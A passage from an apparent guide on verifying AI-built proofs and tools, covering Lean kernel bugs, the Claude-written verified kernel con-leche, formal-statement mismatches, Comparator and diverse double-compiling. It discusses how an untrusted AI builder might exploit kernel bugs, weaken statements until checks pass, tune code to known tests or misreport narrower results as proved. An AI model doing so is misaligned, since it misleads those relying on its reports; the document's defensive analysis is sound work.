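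The same effect can also fit more than one explanation. If replacing two heads' outputs changes the answer from "Mary" to "Alice", the heads carry information that determines the name. They might copy the name itself or pass on its position in the sentence for a later component to look up. A careful tester can compare these explanations by making the answer's position differ between the two sentences, since they then predict different results, but there are always other explanations that nobody has thought of.

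A dishonest builder can exploit this without filing a false prediction. It could label a component "detects requests for dangerous information" and correctly predict that disabling the component makes the model answer such requests. But the component might detect only a few common phrases, so the model would answer any dangerous request that avoids them, even with the component enabled. The file would still pass on every input that contains one of the phrases. To show that the label is wrong, the tester has to write dangerous requests in other words, testing what the label would lead a user to expect as well as what the builder chose to predict.

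## Proof checkers: several kernels, and one written by an AI

The soundness of a Lean kernel has an exact definition, unlike the label on an attention head. In 2026, after a summer in which people using AI systems found a series of errors in the existing Lean kernels, Claude wrote a Lean kernel and proved that it is sound.

### How Lean checks a proof

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, commands such as "simplify both sides" that Lean turns into a proof term. The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. For 2 + 2 = 4, the term can be `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself. The kernel calculates 2 + 2, gets 4 on both sides and accepts the proof. Given the same term for 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel gets 4 and 5 and rejects it. According to Lean's manual, errors in tactics don't threaten soundness, because the kernel rejects any bad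 term that a faulty tactic produces.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how kernels work, also describes a harder task for the kernel, which is handling inductive types. Users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to confirm that the definition is legitimate and derive its induction rule. Definitions can be nested, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Several of the errors of 2026 were in the code for inductive types.

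A Lean project can contain malicious code that runs during compilation and can tamper with the memory of a kernel in the same process. Exporting the proof and checking it again with another program avoids this risk, because an exported proof is only data. It also allows differential testing, which Lean (2026) recommended for kernels in slides from June, before the summer's errors.

Five kernels matter most here.

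| Kernel | Language | Origin | Soundness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Lean's developers | None |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately by Chris Bailey | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro's port of the official kernel | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Yes |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Yes, through con-leche's |

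*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents lean4lean as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official checker. Carneiro wrote it in Lean because Lean allows proofs about the checker itself. But according to the project's description, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the program derives directly from the official checker's C++ code, probably has some of the same bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation".

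### The Collatz "disproof"

On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use the bug only from inside the kernel's own process, where cruder attacks already worked.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, which the official kernel accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

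*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the false proof to two unrelated mistakes. The official kernel lacked a check on part of a nested inductive type. Nanoda had that check, but a week-old version of Nanoda lacked a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both gaps. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel's. Carneiro's soundness proof did not yet cover that code, and de Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

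Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and nanoda already had a fix by the time Kumar published. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models capable of finding such bugs had just become available. Keeping both kernels up to date would have been enough to stop the AI if it had read the report, but updating offers less protection if models can find an unknown bug in each kernel and combine the two.

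Some people proposed that Lean restrict metaprogramming, the feature that let Kumar's proof bypass Lean's ordinary front end and reach the bug. The front end would have rejected the bad definition. De Moura called the proposal misguided because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing compiled files directly or altering memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the official kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, which led to six fixes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. According to the release notes that Lean (2026) published on 10 August, one of the six was a soundness bug that survived export. Two were soundness bugs that did not survive export, and a fourth may have been the same kind. The other two were not known to let anything false through. If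 a bug does not survive export, rechecking the exported proof with the official kernel is enough to catch it, so only one of the six required a separate kernel.

### The case against a second kernel

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

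Paulson prefers the approach of LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner designed half a century ago. In an LCF-style system, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only a few functions in the kernel can create one. A typical function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. The kernel can also be very small. Isabelle's developers build inductive types outside the kernel, from more basic principles, so a mistake in that construction can't lead to a contradiction as it can in Lean, which puts inductive types in the kernel. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

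De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives a more favourable account of the same facts. Getting an invalid proof past two kernels had required two distinct bugs. One of them was already fixed, but the version being run did not yet include the fix. Lean's public checking service now runs nanoda by default, and the service's developers follow changes to nanoda daily.

The bugs Selsam found also provide the kind of case Paulson had not seen, in which the official kernel had an error and nanoda caught it. They don't entirely settle the argument, because Selsam found them by looking for flaws in the official kernel rather than through a routine second check that failed. But for someone receiving a proof from an untrusted builder, it matters more that the second kernel rejects the false proof than that it reveals the bug first.

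Paulson's argument is stronger on the separate question of kernel size. Lean's developers have partly accepted it, and are simplifying the logic that a kernel has to implement and working on smaller kernels. But LCF-style systems have a drawback when the builder is untrusted, because rechecking a proof normally means running the builder's script inside the proof assistant. A Lean user can check an exported proof without running any of the builder's code, and de Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms.

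### A checker that justified every step

According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026. They were also writing more and longer proofs, and some people began to wonder whether an agent might secretly exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner calls this worry theoretical. By December, he had seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but he had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

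That is one expert's experience, not a systematic search. Lean users can partly test for such cheating afterwards by rechecking stored proofs with a corrected kernel, which should reject any proof that depended on the bug.

Breitner thought the real remedy was a kernel with its own proof of soundness. Since the theory behind lean4lean's proof was unfinished, he first tried something less ambitious. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in a simpler system based on set theory. He called this a verifying checker, as opposed to a verified one. Like the certifying algorithms described earlier, it would show that each accepted proof was sound without showing anything about the checker as a whole.

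The method gives every Lean expression e a meaning [e] in set theory. When the checker simplifies e to e′, it has to prove that [e] = [e′]. When it decides that e has type t, it has to prove that [e] is a member of [t].

After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. Constructing and copying the set-theoretic statements took a lot of extra work. A subtler problem was that the checker needed extra proofs for steps that are trivial for an ordinary kernel, such as replacing "the function that adds 1 to x, applied to 2" with "2 + 1". It may have proved that the whole expression denotes a member of some set, but not that its first part denotes a function or that 2 is a permitted input. An ordinary kernel can get these facts from Lean's typing rules, but the new checker had to prove them again each time, which Breitner calls a "certification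 tax".

He abandoned the project but kept a tool that came out of it. The tool constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the construction follows the expected rules. This is close to what Paulson had asked for. The tool moves the complicated part of the kernel into ordinary proofs, where a mistake can't make Lean accept something false.

### Con-leche and its theorem

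Lean 4.35.0, released in October, included con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura writes that the Claude models Fable and Opus implemented it and proved it consistent "under heavy supervision" by Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the full list of definitions and theorems that a kernel has accepted. A model assigns a set to every type in the list, and to every term a member of its type's set. The model follows an earlier one by Carneiro, which works like this:

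| In Lean | In set theory |
|---|---|
| The type of natural numbers | The set {0, 1, 2, …} |
| The number 2 | A member of that set |
| The true statement 2 + 2 = 4 | A set with one member |
| The false statement 2 + 2 = 5 | The empty set |

In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type. Suppose a builder submits a term p as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. If con-leche accepted p, there would be a model in which p denotes a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can't accept any such term.

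The theorem covers every possible input, including any that contain a secret mark. A kernel that accepted anything with such a mark would accept some false proof, and the theorem rules this out whether or not anyone ever finds the mark. It also doesn't matter whether Claude was careless or had tuned the kernel to known tests, because if the code let a false proof through, the theorem would be false and could not have a correct proof.

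The theorem doesn't cover rejections. A kernel that rejected every proof would satisfy it, so con-leche still needs testing on valid proofs. In the Lean Kernel Arena's results from late November, con-leche gave no wrong verdicts. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs, rejected 94 of the 97 invalid ones, and declined the other nine.

### Why the argument is not circular

Con-leche was built because the official kernel might have bugs, yet the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Using con-leche still reduces reliance on the official kernel, which has to check only that one fixed, public proof correctly. Con-leche can check everything that comes later, so an untrusted builder no longer gets another chance to exploit a bug in the official kernel with each new proof.

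That one proof could still be invalid in two ways. It might contain an honest mistake hidden by an unknown kernel bug. This is unlikely, because the official kernel's known soundness bugs needed odd definitions that people don't write by accident. Or Claude might have exploited a bug deliberately. Having other kernels check the same proof defends against both.

The Arena makes this easy because one of its tests, named con-leche, appears to be an export of the project itself. Of the Arena's 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Seven decline it or run out of time or memory. Two reject it, but their rejections are weak evidence, since one wrongly rejects 21 of the Arena's valid proofs and the other 64. Con-leche is among the 27, but its result shouldn't count, since an unsound kernel might well accept a false proof of its own soundness.

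Con-leche's theorem assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are not quite enough. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that translating this kind of type theory into set theory also takes a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large to construct from smaller ones using ZFC.

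This assumption adds little for anyone who already trusts Lean's logic. Earlier work showed that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) strengthen this result by proving that any statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that set theory. Someone who doubts inaccessible cardinals still has reason to ask whether a particular Lean proof needs them, and a kernel's verdict does not show this.

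### Con-ron and the other checkers

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code, but people run the program that Lean's compiler produces from that code. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

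Being a port was a weakness for Lean4lean, because it copied the official kernel's bug. Copying is much less of a problem for con-ron, because the algorithm it copies has a proof. But con-ron can't serve as an independent check on that proof. If con-leche's theorem turned out to state the wrong thing, con-ron would have the same flaw. Nanoda is more useful against that possibility because it isn't based on con-leche.

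The proof has not made con-leche slow. De Moura reports that on all of Mathlib it executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. In the Arena's late November results, which convert instruction counts into standard processor time, con-leche took 17.0 minutes on Mathlib and the official kernel took 33.7.

Some unverified kernels are much faster still. Nano-lean, written in Rust, took 63 seconds and gave the expected verdict on all 247 tests with a known answer. This is weaker evidence than con-leche's theorem, which covers all invalid proofs, because the tests checked Nano-lean on only 97 of them. Anyone can also download the smaller tests, so an author or an AI can keep repairing a kernel until it passes them.

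The Arena had five checkers in February, according to Breitner's messages in the *Zulip Chat Archive*. It now has 36, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language. Having many kernels is less reassuring than it seems, because some make the same mistake. Nine of the 36 accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same invalid proof. The six are written in five languages, and one is vow-lean-kernel, whose page describes it as sound by construction. Two pairs among the six have similar names and probably share a design, but even the rest agree on this mistake more than independent errors would predict.

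Lean's developers have made it easy to check one project with several kernels. The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which isolates the process from the rest of the machine. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The normal version might continue and give a wrong answer.

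### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude. So the same family of models had helped to produce both the proof and one of the main programs for checking it.

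*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the results from the first day. The exported proof file is about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 threads. Nanoda also accepted the proof, in just under 28 minutes with 80 threads. Lean4lean checked the 175,187 compiled modules one at a time. Five of them exceeded its default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

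The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it contains an inductive type they didn't support. Declining was safer than guessing, and it isn't evidence against the proof. A newer development version of con-leche accepted the proof. Anyone who relies on that result should confirm that con-leche's soundness proof also passes for that exact version, since a soundness proof for earlier code doesn't cover features added later.

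Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which gives Claude a third role in this case. A sceptic could reasonably object to relying on his page alone, but other people had also checked the proof by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other authors had all accepted that file. The communities declared full confidence in the proof.

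That confidence would be justified even without con-leche. Bailey wrote nanoda long before this proof existed, and a false proof would have had to exploit errors in several kernels at once. Con-leche makes the conclusion depend less on how independent those kernels are.

### What must still be trusted

Someone who accepts a proof because con-leche accepted it has to trust that con-leche's theorem means what people think it means. A person has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and check that the theorem covers the code that runs, from reading the file to printing the verdict. The attack on Philipp's checker went through code that the checker's soundness proof did not cover.

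The trusted base also includes the consistency of the set theory, the compiler, the runtime, the machine, and either the official kernel's verdict on that theorem or the agreement of the other kernels that have checked it. Con-ron reduces the risk from the compiler and the runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such failure, in which a bug in Lean's runtime, not its kernel, made a nonsensical proof appear checked.

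Large libraries may also be difficult to check with several kernels. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels can't handle projects that large. Until that changes, users of the largest libraries, which are also the ones people are least able to read, may have to depend on the official kernel alone.

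Even a perfect kernel shows only that a proof proves its formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) stresses that someone still has to check whether that statement is the one the builder claimed to have proved.

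## Checking that a formal statement means what is claimed

A bug-free kernel can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a two-line definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which states that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because a definition can express a false statement. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the formal proof Anthropic released in September 2026 avoids this mistake by requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero.

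A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows a, b and c to be zero is false, so a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. The mistake would do little harm to someone waiting for a proof, but it would matter if a builder claimed to have refuted the theorem, because setting all three to zero refutes the misstated version. A statement that is true but weaker than the claim is more dangerous. For example, a builder could correctly require a, b and c to be greater than zero, but also require n to be a multiple of 4. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, even though it covers only cases that Fermat's own methods settled. A careless builder can make either mistake, but one that keeps revising its work until Lean accepts it will end up with a statement that is too weak.

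### Four questions about a Lean project

Xena's post recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, especially one written by an AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, using only Lean's standard axioms?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the official kernel?

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why the first question matters. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only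 the paper's Corollary 5.4.

The difference between what a formal statement means and what is claimed can be easy to miss, even when the formal result is important. In December, OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere topologically but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that at least one exists, which is enough to refute a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but OpenAI's release note says the Lean proof does not cover this.

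The code may not compile; one user in the *Zulip Chat Archive* complained in December 2025 that AI-written proofs often failed to. Compiling can also require a very large computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. A second attempt succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling a Lean project is safer in a sandbox, because it runs code that could delete files.

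An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a builder could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the list should contain no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If part of the proof is missing, the list also includes `sorryAx`. For the fourth question, the tester can rerun the proof through other kernels, as described earlier.

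Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when a website written by AI put these questions to its own 26 Lean files.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Match | 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved |
| Compilation | 24 files compiled under the newest Lean release |
| Axioms | All standard, but 8 theorems now used one that their pages had ruled out |
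| Other kernels | After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26 files |

The kernels agreed completely, but that had no bearing on the 13 overstatements. AI agents found those by reading, and they listed 20 more possible mismatches for later correction. In most of the 20, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing the definition was supposed to represent.

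### Checking a proof against someone else's statement

The same chapter of the Lean Language Reference classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious" and recommends checking them with the program comparator. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file, which holds the statement with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The builder supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* describes, the program then works in five steps:

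1. Compile the challenge file in a sandbox and export the result.
2. Do the same with the solution file.
3. Confirm that the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both.
4. Confirm that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Run the proof through the official kernel and, if the user wishes, nanoda.

Step 3 prevents the builder from changing what the words mean. Suppose the challenge is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A builder could define "prime" to mean "odd" and prove a theorem whose statement looks identical to the challenge. Comparator would find the changed definition and reject the solution.

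This greatly reduces the reading. In 2026 Levent Alpöge disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result is that for every C > 0 there are arbitrarily large n for which some set of n points has more than

n^(1 + C / log log n)

such pairs. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* tells auditors to read only the challenge file, which defines the count and states the theorem using nothing beyond Mathlib. They still need to know which slips matter. Counting every pair twice would be harmless, because a slightly larger C makes up for the factor of two. Choosing n before C would make the statement false, because n points have fewer than n² pairs and C could be as large as one likes.

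Comparator's guarantee depends on the challenge file being correct, so one participant in the *Zulip Chat Archive* warned against generating that file from an untrusted source such as an AI. The tester must also avoid compiling the solution beforehand, because malicious code in it could alter the challenge. Another participant pointed out that identical text in two files can produce different formal objects, so such a tool may also reject an honest proof.

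Some challenges leave a definition for the builder to fill in, which creates another loophole. To ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a tester might request a definition of `Answer` and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when `Answer` does. The tester expects `Answer` to be "true" or "false", but a builder can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the builder supplies a definition.

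### The limits of automatic translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no program can, in general, reliably translate mathematics into Lean. They separate two tasks. In one, people already have a correct formal statement, and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to a Lean proof. In the other, the AI must translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning.

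Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation. The researchers found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where a bound needs four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean version. They accept that the Lean code shows that the final theorem is correct, but the mismatch still matters to someone who wants to understand the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas.

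Their impossibility argument concerns the second task, and it uses a definition that may not refer to anything. Imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. It picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is elementary, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. A faithful translator must translate the remark when N exists and decline when it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if k is at least 9, no program can always tell which case it faces, even with the help of an oracle for the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops.

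Lean does not catch the mistake. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But a Lean translation can define N with a function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. N is then 0 and r is 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

The theorem has little bearing on a person who checks one short statement. It rules out a program that is right about every member of an infinite family, but the person has only one case to decide, and here one line of algebra settles it. Similarly, no program can detect every infinite loop, but programmers can still check a particular loop. A translator could also write "if N is the smallest such number, then …". This claims less than the textbook, which assumes that N exists, but it makes the assumption explicit to the reader.

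The empty-set example is more useful in practice. Lean's libraries also define 1/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. A reader should therefore check every division, subtraction and minimum in a statement for inputs where the ordinary operation has no answer.

Experience with large translations gives a stronger reason for caution than the theorem does. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as formalised. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who could not find any of these formalised statements without a fatal error.

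A stricter process seems to help. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents a system in which some agents write Lean code and others review it. The system compares each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it, then fingerprints the statement so that later changes can be detected. It found the published error in each of three statistics papers that already had public corrections. Without this process, the same language model reported some results as proved even though its formal statements were narrower than the paper's. Three papers are a small sample, but comparing the statement first is sensible whoever does the work, because the statement is then settled before anyone has a reason to weaken it to make the proof easier.

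### Specifications of verified tools

A verified tool has the same weakness as a verified theorem, because the proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose a builder proves that a compression program satisfies

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x. A program that leaves all files unchanged satisfies this too. The equation also places no requirement on how the program handles a damaged or malicious archive that it did not create.

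Such gaps occur in real software. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how Claude tested a verified compression library with 16 fuzzers, programs that supply many random or malformed inputs. In about 19 hours and 106 million runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the library and one memory flaw. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that one of the two underlying bugs was in a parser that had no proofs. The theorem about the rest of the library was still true, but people who had heard that the library was verified could easily have assumed that the parser was too.

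A weak specification for an interpretability tool can be harder to spot. A builder might prove that each probability a reported circuit outputs is within δ of the full model's. If δ is 1, every circuit meets the specification, including an empty one.

### Testing a specification

The tester can try a definition on examples and non-examples. Suppose a builder defines a natural number n as prime if its only divisors are 1 and n. This definition correctly accepts 2, 3 and 5 and rejects 4 and 6, but it also accepts 1, which is not prime. Ordinary cases would not reveal the mistake, so the tester should include edge cases such as 0, 1 and the empty list.

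Another test is to try to prove the consequences a specification should have. From the compression equation, the tester can prove that two different files never produce the same archive. But the tester can't prove that a file of a million zeros gets smaller, which shows that the specification doesn't require compression. The tester can also look for a useless program that meets the specification, as the reviewing agent in Andrews and Zhang's work on Python does.

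The tester should also confirm that something satisfies the theorem's assumptions. For example, a theorem about an image classifier might assume that every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and also, because someone confused the units, that the average brightness is above 100. No image meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of any classifier. Trying to prove that one real image meets both would expose the error.

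Two people can also formalise the same idea separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions agree. They should compare definitions rather than finished theorems, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, so Lean can prove two proven theorems equivalent whatever they mean. If only one person's definition of a prime excludes 1, a proof that the definitions agree for every n will fail at n = 1. The comparison won't catch a misunderstanding that both people share. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence can have more than one faithful translation. The people who wanted the tool then have to decide which one they meant.

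The people who review formal statements can also be tested. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game in which a language model produces two translations of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and people have to find the error. They used the game for teaching, but it would also show how many planted errors a reviewer misses.

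### Reading the definitions

After these tests, somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, or trust a person who has. Mathlib reduces this work because experts have checked its definitions. Hales puts its size at more than 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, but any one statement uses only some of them.

Statements that go beyond Mathlib take much more reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The relevant definitions fill about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI. Xena's post reports that, as of November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic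 groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

The author considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable for omissions. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a mistaken definition had left one out, the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove. In the extreme case, one family on the list could include every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the definitions where a mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

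## Trusting the compiler and machine under the tool

A tester can read every line of a tool's source code, or prove that it meets the right specification, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. If the compiler adds something of its own, reading the source will not reveal it.

### Thompson's altered compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to make such an addition permanent. He altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and produced a version that also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration. But the C compiler is itself a C program, and programmers build each new version with the previous one. Thompson therefore made the compiler recognise its own source too, and insert both alterations whenever it compiled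 that source. He could then delete them from the source, because the altered compiler would still put them into any new compiler built from the clean source, and that compiler would add the secret password to the login program.

A compiler binary can hold information that no source file contains, as a harmless example shows. In C, `\v` stands for a character whose code is 11. Someone adding support for `\v` to the compiler has to write the number 11 in its source once. After compiling that version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new binary already translates `\v` as 11. The source then no longer contains the number, but every later compiler descended from that binary still translates `\v` as 11.

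Thompson also tried the attack on real users. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that a bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte every time they recompiled it. The users noticed and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood what had happened. Cruder attacks have spread much further. In 2015, a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

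Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. For an AI-built tool, the obvious precaution is to refuse the builder's binary and compile the source with a compiler the builder didn't supply. This is enough unless the builder could also have altered that compiler, for example as an agent that maintains it or runs the server that builds it.

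### Diverse double-compiling

There is a way to check the compiler itself. Henry Spencer suggested it in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail and gave a formal proof. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the tester does the following:

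1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

Step 1 only confirms that the tester can repeat the build, and a well-made altered compiler would pass it. In step 2, B's machine code will look quite different from A's, because T translates programs in its own way. But if A is unaltered, A and B both do what S specifies, so they must produce the same file when given S as input, just as two different programs for adding 2 and 2 both print 4. A produces a copy of itself and B produces C, so C must be identical to A.

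If A contains an alteration that is missing from S, the files will differ. A played no part in making B or C, so the alteration could not get into them.

The method requires the compiler to produce the same file every time it compiles the same source. T must also compile S correctly, including any non-standard features that S uses. Most importantly, T must not contain the same alteration. It can be slow, buggy or malicious in other ways, as long as this does not affect how it compiles S. The tester needs a trustworthy machine for the comparison, since an attacker who controls the machine could replace C with a copy of A.

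Wheeler argues that the common failures Knight and Leveson found don't undermine this approach, because their programs had to agree on a million inputs, while here only one input matters, the compiler's source. The comparison would miss an error that both compilers happened to make in translating that source, but they are very unlikely to insert the same self-copying code by accident.

Using T for everything would only move the problem, because the tester would then have to trust T completely. With the comparison, an attacker has to alter both compilers, and the tester can choose T after the attack or write it privately. AI agents can write T with little effort, especially since it only has to compile one program and can lack most of the features people want in a compiler.

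### What Wheeler's experiments showed

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers.

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | First comparison | Final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | Different | Identical after two repairs |
| A small Lisp compiler | CLISP | Identical | Identical |
| The same Lisp compiler, altered | CLISP | Different | Different |
| GCC's C compiler | Intel's icc | Different | Identical after a corrected build |

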